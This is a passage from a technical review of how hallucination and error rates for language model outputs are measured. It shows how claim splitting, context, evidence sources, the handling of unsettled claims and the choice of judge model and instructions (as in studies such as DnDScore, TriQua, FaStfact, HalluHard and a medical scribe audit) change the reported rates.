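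Jiang's group had no human labels for these texts, so it is unclear whether 28.7% is closer to the truth. They tested only whether Core stops bad text from outscoring good text. Some of the drop may come from coarser claims rather than the removal of trivial ones, because Core can also select a compound claim over its parts, and a compound claim fails if any part is wrong.

### Claims cut off from their context

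A claim can change its meaning when a splitter removes it from its sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the splitter drops the exclusion, the correct statement becomes a false claim, because those departments have inhabitants as well.

Splitting can also have the opposite effect and give a text credit for an absurd sentence. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) imagine a text that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. One of the resulting claims, "He was a director", is true and would earn the text credit.

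Other claims become ambiguous. Several princes have been called Daniel, so a judge may reject the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family if it matches the name to the wrong one. The claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper" could be true of many people.

A splitter can also make an honest sentence misleading. If the lighthouse answer had explained that no ship has struck the reef since 1990 because the harbour had closed, a splitter might have extracted only the claim that no ship has struck the reef since 1990. A strict judge could flag that technically true claim as misleading, even though the answer included the explanation.

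Writing the missing context back into each claim creates new problems. The expanded claim again contains several facts, and it may be unclear which one the judge should check. A correct claim can also fail if the added context is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that a Mexican wrestler began his wrestling career was correct, but the expanded version gave him another wrestler's real name, and the judge rejected it.

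DnDScore therefore gives the judge both versions and the reference document, with instructions to check the short claim and use the expanded one only for context. Wanner and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives on biographies from the same 12 models as in the earlier splitting study, again with a small Llama model as the judge.

| What the judge receives | Claims per biography | Supported |
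|---|---|---|
| Short claims alone | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Claims with context written in after splitting | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Claims split from a sentence with context already written in | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Short claims, with the original sentence for context | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Short claims, with their expanded versions for context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| Claims split from an expanded sentence, with that sentence for context | 45.5 | 61.5% |

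The implied error rate falls from 67.0% to 38.5%, a far larger range than the five prompted splitters produced. So how much context the judge receives can matter more than how many claims it checks. Redundancy matters less in this data. Core removed almost half of the short claims, but the score only moved from 33.0% to 32.3%.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that the plain method was raising false alarms that DnDScore removes. Another experiment used a single prompt to write the short and expanded claims together, then compared verdicts on the short claims alone with DnDScore's verdicts. About 16.5% of verdicts changed from unsupported to supported, and only 0.5% changed the other way. When the judge received only the expanded claims, nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved claims in which a name had replaced a pronoun.

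Mistakes by the judge could also explain such a lopsided change. The context comes from the text being checked, so a weak judge might accept a claim because the accompanying sentence repeats it, even if the reference document doesn't support it. DnDScore's main comparison has no human labels that could distinguish between these explanations, so the experiment shows that context changes the rate a great deal, but not how much of that change is an improvement.

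### The best claim size depends on the judge

Later studies compared judges' verdicts with human labels, so they can show which splits lead to fewer mistakes. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, started with facts that human annotators had labelled for FActScore and repeatedly merged them in pairs, up to 16 facts per claim. They called the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts "atomicity", so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with 16 has atomicity 4. They also split single facts into partly empty claims, such as "String exists" for a book titled *The String*.

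Three small judge models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, checked these claims. A judge's confidence is the absolute difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". When the judges could retrieve evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident with one fact per claim, an older Llama 7B with two, and T5-3B with four. A splitter that suits one judge may therefore be too fine or too coarse for another.

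Lu's group then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it whenever splitting raised the judge's confidence. On claims with two or four facts, the program increased average confidence by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with existing splitting prompts. On claims from PerplexityAI's biographies, accuracy also rose by an average of 0.12.

On ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and in some cases accuracy fell sharply. For four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.89 with the existing splitting prompts and 0.65 with the trained program. Although confidence and accuracy correlated closely across the whole experiment (0.88), confidence was evidently not a safe target for training. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the judge.

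In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues trained a splitter with rewards for both correct verdicts and well-formed claims. They tested it on six sets of text with known labels, ranging from single sentences to long chatbot answers. They scored it by macro-F1, which weights performance on supported and unsupported text equally and has a maximum of 100.

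FActScore's splitting prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and led to a macro-F1 of 65.5. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and reached 69.8, and the trained splitter produced 8.1 and reached 71.8. Scores rose as the number of claims fell across these three, but Lu's method, which produced just 1.7 claims per text in this test, reached only 65.9. It also used a different judge, so the splitting may not account for all of the difference. The number of claims is not the only thing that matters, since VeriScore's prompt and the trained splitter produced almost the same number but scored two points apart.

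On the long answers, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Lu's method produced claims that were too coarse. It caught 8.0% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the supported ones. The trained splitter, with about 31 claims per answer, caught 50.0% and wrongly flagged 38.9%. If a fifth of the answers were truly unsupported, the first system would report an error rate of about 7% and the second about 41%. Neither system is very useful for measuring error rates, since both flag supported answers almost as often as unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that searching for evidence on a large block of text seldom brings up the page that contradicts one detail in it.

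They also paired the trained splitter with a judge it hadn't trained with. Macro-F1 dropped from 78.6 to 63.3 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims and from 59.2 to 18.7 on the Bing answers. On the Bing answers, the new judge scored higher (24.9) with claims the splitter had produced before training. The training had fitted the splitter to one judge, which is roughly what one would expect from Lu's results.

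### Does splitting still help strong judges?

The judges in all these experiments were small by today's standards, and most of the 2024 splitters used GPT-3.5. *Decomposition Dilemmas* by Hu, Long and Wang, which Lu's paper cites, found that splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones. TriQua, from August 2026, has the best evidence here on current judges, covering five models with up to 744 billion parameters.

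TriQua keeps the context attached to a claim without treating the whole claim as right or wrong. It splits the sentence about France into a core fact (France has a population of 64.5 million) and two qualifiers (the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments). The judge receives all three parts together and marks the ones that are wrong. Each part then counts separately in the score, so a wrong year adds one error out of three units. Most earlier methods used the same unit for judging and counting.

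In one test, Liu and colleagues used ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims with their evidence, to compare TriQua with VeriScore, with RefChecker (which splits text into bare subject, relation and object triples) and with a judge that read each claim whole. These are the overall F1 scores.

| Judge | Whole claim | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
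| Qwen3.5 122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 744B | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |

All five judges did best overall when they read the claim whole and worst when they read bare triples. Judging whole claims beat TriQua by 0.3 to 4.1 points overall, but it was not the best method in every part of the collection. With GLM-5, for example, VeriScore did better on the scientific claims, though there were only 89 of those.

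Splitting claims with TriQua made Qwen3.5 122B a stricter judge. It caught about 96% of the unsupported claims with or without splitting, but splitting raised its false-alarm rate from 19.2% to 26.6%, because one rejected part is enough to fail a whole claim. If 5% of claims were wrong and these rates held, the measured error rate would rise from 23% to 30%, with almost no extra errors found.

Some of those extra flags may be justified. Liu's group examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but the dataset and the whole-claim judge had accepted. The two main causes of disagreement were excessive strictness by TriQua and flawed or ambiguous claims or labels in the dataset.

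When claims are short and the evidence is supplied, splitting no longer helps strong judges and often hurts them. Splitting might still help with long answers, where a judge usually has to find its own evidence and a narrow claim may make a better search query than a paragraph. ClearFacts doesn't test this because it involves no searching. Calculating a claim-level error rate also requires some form of splitting.

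Liu's group also used TriQua to score 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already checked fact by fact. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points per biography, depending on the judge. The gap was 8.7 to 9.0 points for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker. When the researchers counted each TriQua claim and its qualifiers as a single unit, TriQua's gap grew to 9.2 to 10.1 points. Judging a claim in context and then counting its parts separately therefore came closest to the human scores, though the improvement is small. The researchers did not compare these methods with a judge that read each biography whole.

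This result can't show that small units are the correct ones to count. The human score is a share of atomic facts, because the annotators labelled facts of that size, and this gives an advantage to methods that count similar units. If the annotators had marked whole sentences as right or wrong, the human error rate for the same biographies would have been different, and a method that counts larger units might have matched it better.

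## Experiments that change the evidence and the treatment of unsettled claims

A judge may label a claim "not supported" because the evidence refutes it, as with the lighthouse's opening date, or because the evidence leaves it unsettled, as with the first keeper's earlier career. If the source is right, a refuted claim is wrong, but an unsettled claim may still be true.

VeriScore's annotators marked a claim inconclusive when the search results didn't settle some part of it (128 of 320 claims) or contradicted one another about it (7 claims). *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge separate labels for refuted claims, conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence, but all three count as "non-supported" in the final score. The judge can also label a claim "unverifiable" if it is an opinion or too ambiguous to check, and those claims are not counted.

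### One set of verdicts, three error rates

Let s, r and u be the shares of claims that are supported, refuted and unsettled. The error rate is r + u if unsettled claims count as errors, r if they count as correct, and r / (r + s) if they are left out.

The 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people label for VeriScore show how much these error rates can differ. FaStfact includes 400 answers that people checked claim by claim. Its published label shares allow the same calculation for the LongFact questions and for HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions that includes requests for advice and essays.

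| | VeriScore's sample | LongFact answers | HelloBench answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims unsettled | 42.2% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Error rate, unsettled claims as errors | 45.0% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| Error rate, unsettled claims as correct | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Error rate, unsettled claims left out | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

With unsettled claims left out, the first two samples have practically the same error rate. With unsettled claims as errors, the first has three times the rate of the second. (VeriScore's annotators worked only from search snippets and FaStfact's could search for themselves, which may explain part of the difference, though the answers were different too.)

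The first two counting rules give the limits of the true rate, assuming the settled verdicts are right. If a share k of the unsettled claims is wrong, the true rate is r + k × u. For VeriScore's sample, that is 7.0% if one unsettled claim in ten is wrong and 23.9% if half are. Leaving out the unsettled claims amounts to assuming that they are wrong at the same rate as the settled ones, here 4.9%. That seems optimistic, since a model probably makes more mistakes about things that few people have written about.

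The choice of rule can also change which model has the lower error rate. Suppose that out of 100 claims each, model A has 4 refuted and 6 unsettled, and model B has 2 refuted and 13 unsettled. A has the lower rate if unsettled claims count as errors (10% against 15%), but B has the lower rate under either of the other rules.

### Ten judges with the same evidence

The number of claims left unsettled depends partly on the judge, even when the evidence is fixed. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the same 293 claims and, for each claim, the same packet of up to eight passages. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are built from Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims with evidence from the web. The benchmarks label 215 of these claims as definitely supported or refuted.

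Each judge returned a verdict, rated every passage as for or against the claim, and reported how much of the claim the evidence covered. A program then applied validation rules. For example, if a judge answered "supported" without rating any passage as supporting the claim with enough confidence, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". Undecided verdicts therefore came from both the judges and the program.

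| Judge | Undecided, of 215 | By the judge | By the rules | Accuracy before rules | Accuracy after rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17 | 7 | 10 | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 20 | 8 | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37 | 27 | 10 | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43 | 39 | 4 | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 35 | 9 | 71.3% | 68.9% |
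| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 43 | 7 | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 55 | 5 | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 54 | 21 | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 79 | 3 | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The judges left between 8% and 38% of these claims undecided, with the smallest model leaving the fewest. Counting undecided claims as errors instead of as correct would therefore raise the measured error rate on these claims by 8 points with one judge and 38 points with another.

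Of the 476 undecided verdicts, 391 came from the judges themselves and 85 from the rules. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 114 verdicts. These changes removed 57 correct answers and added 22, while the other 35 did not affect accuracy. The rules lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average, but the effect varied widely between judges. Qwen3.5 9B and Muse Glimmer had the same accuracy before the rules were applied and differed by more than six points afterwards, mostly because Muse Glimmer often reported too little coverage for its "supported" verdicts to pass the rules.

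Some of the undecided verdicts may have been right. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether these packets contained enough evidence to decide each claim. At least seven of the ten judges declined to decide the same 26 claims, which could mean that those packets contained too little evidence or that the claims were hard.

A separate test traced the evidence properly, but with only one judge, Qwen3.5 9B. Thirty-four claims with a definite label ended with the verdict "not enough information", and for 33 of them the judge had received all the evidence that the benchmark's annotators cited. Of those 33, the judge itself declined to decide 15, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

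Many of the judge's own refusals look like a higher standard of proof than the annotators had used. It wouldn't accept that a film described as science fiction wasn't a horror film, or that a story traced to a satirical website was false. In other cases it didn't divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these categories and nobody validated them independently, but the split between the judge and the rules comes straight from the saved replies.)

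The rules made cruder mistakes. One rule, which the ten-judge comparison didn't use, required a second check of any claim that reported what somebody had said. The program identified these claims by searching for reporting verbs, so it mistook the noun "states" for a verb in a claim about the share of revenue that goes to Nigerian states. This rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

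In another failure, the judge correctly concluded that the evidence refuted a claim that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the contradiction and recorded "not enough information". Across the ten judges, 27 replies had a verdict that conflicted with all of the judge's confident passage ratings. Taking the verdict from the passage ratings would have given the right label in 19 of them.

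So an unsettled verdict can come from missing evidence, a cautious judge, or a badly filled-in form. If a pipeline counts unsettled claims as errors, all three add to the measured error rate of the model that wrote the answer.

### Snippets, whole pages and long claims

Missing evidence is still a common cause. VeriScore gives its judge only the title, link and snippet of each search result. When people checked these results for the 320 claims, the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the tenth result only 13.3%.

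Long claims are particularly hard to check with snippets. Song and colleagues compared 200 claims from FActScore's biographies with 200 from GPT-4's answers to ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The biography claims averaged 7 words and the ELI5 claims 12. Many of the longer claims connect several facts, and a search can confirm each fact without confirming the connection. One example is the claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 *solidified* Chuck Norris's reputation as a great martial artist. A results page may well confirm the win and the reputation, but whether the win solidified the reputation is a historical judgement.

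Splitting the claim doesn't help, because the connection itself needs checking. They therefore expect long, complex claims to be inconclusive often, although they didn't measure how the proportion of inconclusive claims changes with length. They also read 80 claims from GPT-4o's explanations and continuations of recent non-fiction books, half supported and half unsupported. None of the unsupported claims had direct evidence against it. Some, such as a claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, would have needed a judgement based on many documents.

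FaStfact gives its judge more to read. It downloads the pages behind the search results, which average 7,054 words compared with about 24 for a snippet, and passes the most relevant extracts to the judge. Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a claim that the global smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and its verdict was that there wasn't enough evidence. One of the full pages had a table of annual sales, rising from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Growth fell from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last, so FaStfact's judge marked the claim as refuted. (The average compound growth rate works out at about 37%, so the claim is wrong on that reading as well.)

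Better evidence changes the error rate differently depending on whether unsettled claims count as errors or as correct. The smartphone claim moved from unsettled to refuted, which leaves the rate unchanged if unsettled claims count as errors but raises it if they count as correct. If the page had confirmed the claim, the rate would have fallen with unsettled claims counted as errors and stayed the same with them counted as correct.

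One example can't show how often whole pages change a verdict, and FaStfact's main experiment doesn't isolate their effect either, because it compares complete systems. It uses F1@K′, a variant of F1@K that also penalises a system for finding too many supported claims. Human labels gave a score of 0.792, compared with 0.780 from FaStfact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. Besides using whole pages, FaStfact extracts claims differently and skips the search when the extracting model is confident enough, which happened for about two thirds of the claims in GPT-4o's answers. The annotators also started from FaStfact's own output, which may have favoured it. And if short snippets mainly caused true claims to fail, VeriScore and SAFE should have scored the answers too low, but they scored them too high.

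Pavlíček and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the evidence and keeping the judge and the claims the same. For the two Wikipedia benchmarks, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, they first let Qwen3.5 9B search collections of 46 and 52 passages that the annotations pointed to, then a full copy of Wikipedia with 20.8 million passages. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER and from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0.

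When the judge had the whole of Wikipedia available, nearly all its loss in accuracy was on the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". It got 14 of them right, down from 49, and gave a definite verdict on 48. Complete evidence also reached the judge for fewer of the 128 claims that had any, 109 instead of 127, but it got 101 of those 128 claims right in both conditions.

Nobody checked whether the passages supported those definite verdicts, so some may have been justified. But a larger source can reduce the number of unsettled claims without making the judge more accurate, so a developer who switches to one would still need to check the new verdicts.

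On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when archived web pages replaced the annotators' written answers. The swap changed both the form and the amount of evidence, and for 60 of the 99 claims that cited a web page, at least one cited page wasn't in the archive. Letting a program choose its own searches didn't reliably help. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, this approach used nearly nine model calls per claim and got 54.2% right, compared with 55.7% for a single search.

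### HalluHard: code and citations

The evidence needed to check a claim is sometimes in the answer itself. Suppose a model writes a program that defines a function called `tidy_rows` and later calls it. A judge that extracts the call as a separate claim and searches the web for `tidy_rows` will find nothing, because the function exists only in that program. If unsettled claims count as errors, the call raises the measured error rate even though the code is correct.

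Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, judge each coding answer as a whole, which avoids the inflated error rate that claim-by-claim checking would produce. Their judge, GPT-5 mini with web search, flags an answer if it finds a made-up package, a wrong installation command, or a misused or non-existent function. The paper doesn't report how large the inflation would have been.

The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. Outside coding, the judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source, and reads the full text if it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as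 cited or doesn't fully support the claim.

These are some of the measured hallucination rates, all for models released in 2025.

| Model | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 38.2% |
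| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 30.2% |

The average combines two units, since the coding figure is the share of answers with at least one error and the other three are shares of claims. Without coding, the average for GPT-5.2 with web search rises from 38.2% to 45.7%, while the average for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search rises only from 30.2% to 30.6%.

The hallucination rate includes true statements that have a faulty citation or go beyond their source, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. On the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources still didn't fully support 29.5% of the claims.

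Fan and colleagues count an unsettled claim as a hallucination if the judge can't find the cited source or the citation is too vague to identify one, but not if the cause is a technical problem, such as a blocked page or a site that is down. This is a sensible attempt to separate the model's failures from the search's. However, the instructions for legal claims include "page not found" errors among the technical problems. An invented web address could produce the same error, so the judge could fail to count it as a hallucination.

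The judge also sometimes rejected correct claims. It rejected a citation to a real 2003 US appeals court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, which a human checker then found to be correct. In a review of 100 legal claims, incomplete search results like this were the most common reason the judge was wrong about whether a source existed.

In a smaller comparison, covering about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, the HalluHard judge was sometimes right about a source's content when SAFE was wrong. In half of these cases, SAFE's snippets contained too little of the source's text to decide. In the other half, the judges differed in how literally they expected the source to match the claim's wording.

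### Should an unsupported claim count as an error?

The best reason to count unsettled claims as errors is that made-up details can rarely be refuted. If a model invents a lighthouse keeper's previous career, a judge is unlikely to find a website that lists a different one. If only refuted claims counted as errors, a model could fabricate details about obscure subjects with little effect on its measured error rate. Like the judge, a reader who looks up the keeper and finds nothing has no good reason to rely on the claim, even if it happens to be true.

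But a reader can open the page behind a snippet, ask an expert or visit a library, and so may find support that the judge missed. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether a claim is a hallucination when their system finds no support for it. If such claims count as errors, a developer could lower a model's measured error rate by improving the search engine or the judge, without changing the model.

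The argument for counting unsettled claims as errors is strongest when the task requires the model to provide its own evidence, as HalluHard does. A lawyer who cites a case that nobody can find has made a mistake, even if the legal point is correct. In an ordinary answer without citations, the same rule measures something closer to how much of the text one particular search could not confirm, not the share of statements that are false.

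## Experiments that change the judge or its instructions

Researchers who write a judge's instructions decide whether unsupported claims count as errors, how sure the judge must be before it flags something, and whether small slips count. Fox and colleagues, whose audit of AI medical scribes was the earlier example of a high burden of proof, measured the effect of such rules by giving one model the same alleged errors twice and changing only the instructions. Other researchers have kept the instructions the same and changed the judge model.

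### How the scribe audit counted errors

Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. The consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, simulated American appointments, and scenarios that the researchers wrote. The judges compared each note with the transcript, so this tests faithfulness to a document. The test also counts omissions, which a judge that checks only the claims in a note would miss.

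Two of the products wrongly recorded physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. When one patient's name was inaudible on the recording, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

The count took four steps.

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
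2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and only the 5,898 that it rated medium or high went forward.
3. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each candidate. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both confirmed 423.
4. GPT-5.4 settled the 812 candidates on which they disagreed, and confirmed 195 of them.

That left 618 confirmed findings, with at least one in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The number of separate errors is smaller, because several searches could turn up the same one. One way of grouping the findings gives about 265 distinct errors, and another gives between 352 and 529. The share of notes with an error avoids this problem. (The researchers' company sells evaluation tools, though they released their prompts and verdicts and used none of its products to do the measuring.)

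### The same candidates under two instructions

Fox and colleagues sampled 115 whole notes with 1,295 candidates in total. Claude Opus 5 had already reviewed these candidates under the original instruction to refute whatever it defensibly could and to reject a candidate when uncertain. It then reviewed them under a second instruction, to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before signing it off, even if the fault was minor or arguable. The evidence and the model's settings stayed the same.

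The researchers call the first instruction "strict". It requires strong proof before the model flags anything, so the same model judges the notes more strictly under the "lenient" instruction.

| Reviewer | Burden of proof on the flag | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Confirmed findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
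| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | High | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

With the lower burden of proof, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 902 candidates that it had previously rejected, and it rejected none that it had previously confirmed. If the changes had been random variation between runs, some would have gone the other way. The two instructions seem to set different thresholds on roughly the same scale.

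The percentages in the third column are shares of alleged errors, so 79.0% doesn't mean that most statements in the notes were wrong. The share of notes with an error is closer to what a buyer would want to know, and it ranges from about a quarter to 96.5%. A share of 96.5% is almost useless for comparing products, because a worse product could hardly score higher. The number of findings per note would still distinguish them.

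Changing the judge model also changed the measured error rate, though less than changing the instruction did. Under the same high burden of proof, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A company that used GPT-5.5 as its only judge would have reported errors in more than half of these notes.

A panel that added a second reviewer and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 confirmed a share of candidates only one percentage point higher than Claude Opus 5 alone, a difference within the range of chance. But the panel confirmed 38 candidates that Claude Opus 5 alone had rejected, and rejected 25 that Claude Opus 5 had confirmed. Each method flagged 32 of the 115 notes, but five of the 32 were different, so two judges can produce the same rate while disagreeing about where the errors are.

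The two instructions differ in more than the burden of proof. The first tells the reviewer to reject anything that is clinically immaterial or follows a normal documentation convention, while the second tells it to keep minor faults and matters of documentation practice. The 70-point difference therefore combines the effects of the burden of proof, the severity threshold and the rule about which kinds of fault count.

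A narrower change can also have a large effect. Fox and colleagues cite *Beyond literal summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group of a clinical documentation company. When the researchers relabelled clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

### Some kinds of error depend more on the instruction

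The panel of reviewers applied its high burden of proof unevenly. These are its confirmation rates for seven kinds of candidate across the whole audit.

| Kind of alleged error | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
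| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle the kinds at the top by comparing two pieces of text. If the doctor said two tablets and the note gives one, there isn't much to argue about. The kinds at the bottom require an opinion about what belongs in a note or how firmly a doctor meant something, and an instruction to reject anything defensible will remove most of them. (Some of the pattern may also come from the importance filter, which had already removed more than half of the candidates.)

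In the 115-note sample, eleven categories had at least 20 candidates. Across these categories, the panel confirmed between 2.8% and 30.8% of candidates, while Claude Opus 5, as a single reviewer with the low burden of proof, confirmed between 63.0% and 94.3%. The categories fell in a similar order under both, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 means an identical order). But the highest rate was eleven times the lowest under the panel and one and a half times the lowest under Claude Opus 5.

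Text under the wrong heading was the main exception, with the share of errors confirmed rising from 4.3% to 88.5%. The change in instructions affected whether a misplaced sentence counts as an error. The first instruction allows a reviewer to dismiss it as immaterial or conventional, while the second specifically includes documentation practice. The amount of evidence required probably mattered little, since it is easy to see which heading a sentence is under.

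The instruction affects some kinds of error more than others, so it also changes the measured mix of error types. Misplaced text made up 6.7% of the panel's confirmed findings and 18.0% of the single reviewer's. The choice of model also changed the mix. Under the high burden of proof, omissions made up 22.3% of the findings Claude Opus 5 confirmed and 33.9% of those GPT-5.5 confirmed.

In the full audit, omissions were 23.1% of confirmed findings, compared with between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits with human reviewers. The panel rejected omissions far more often than invented content, so the lower share does not show that these scribes leave out less. Fox and colleagues calculate that omissions would have been the largest class if the panel had confirmed both kinds at the same rate. The audits also covered different products and consultations, so the judging may explain only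 part of the gap.

### Were the rejected candidates real errors?

If the panel had mostly rejected false accusations, its lower count would be the more accurate one. To check this, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons for rejecting 40 alleged omissions. Only one was baseless, because the consultation never contained the supposedly missing fact. In 17 cases the fact wasn't important enough, in nine it wasn't required in that kind of note, and in ten it appeared elsewhere in the note. GPT-5.5 classified the remaining three as wrongly rejected.

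GPT-5.5 was a poor choice of auditor because it was one of the two original reviewers. A physician on the research team checked ten of the rejections, including all three that GPT-5.5 had disputed. The physician agreed with the panel on eight and couldn't judge the other two.

In a later test, the same physician reviewed nine candidates of various kinds that the panel had rated important but still rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine documentation failures. An independent clinician reviewed four others and judged all of them genuine too.

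The two tests used different questions, so their results are less contradictory than they look. In the first, the physician judged whether the study should have counted the omission. In the second, the question was whether the note contained a genuine failure. The candidates also differed, so it isn't clear how much the wording contributed, but human verdicts may depend on the instructions much as a model's do.

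The clinicians' approval is also weak evidence. In the later tests, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, whether the panel had confirmed or rejected them. Nearly every candidate may have been a real error, or people may tend to agree when asked whether an alleged error is genuine. Neither test included invented errors to check whether the clinicians would reject them.

So the audit can't establish which error rate is correct. Most of the rejected omissions seem to have been real differences between the consultation and the note, but the first instruction told the reviewers not to count them. The high burden of proof might suit a patient-safety team, while the low one would be more useful to somebody who wants to know how much editing the notes need.

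### Five judges and a dental coach

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges that were given the same prompts. They trained two small language models, one from the Granite family and one from the Qwen family, to coach dental hygiene students. Each coach answered the same 200 practice scenarios, and each judge marked all 400 answers.

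One question was whether an answer contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined as a claim presented as fact but invented or unsupported by the scenario, including made-up details about the patient. The judge gave each answer a single yes or no, so the result is a response-level error rate. The last two columns below combine the answers from both coaches.

| Judge | Granite coach flagged | Qwen coach flagged | All 400 answers flagged | Flags that no other judge raised |
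|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2 30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 2 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 8 of 69 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 15 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 39 of 121 |

The rates range from 3.5% to 39%, but those two figures are for different coaches. On the same 400 answers, the strictest judge flagged between seven and eight times as many as the most lenient.

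The judges disagreed less about which answers were suspicious than these totals suggest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict on 80.5% of the answers. Given their totals, this means that both flagged the same 56 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged most of what Claude flagged, plus another 65 answers. The scribe experiment had a similar but complete overlap, in which the higher count included everything in the lower one.

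GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. These may be hallucinations that the others missed, or false alarms. If all 39 flags were right, Gemma missed at least 39 hallucinated answers, and since it flagged only 51 answers in total, its sensitivity was at most 57%. If all 39 were wrong, GPT-6.1 Sol had a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. Both figures are plausible for a judge.

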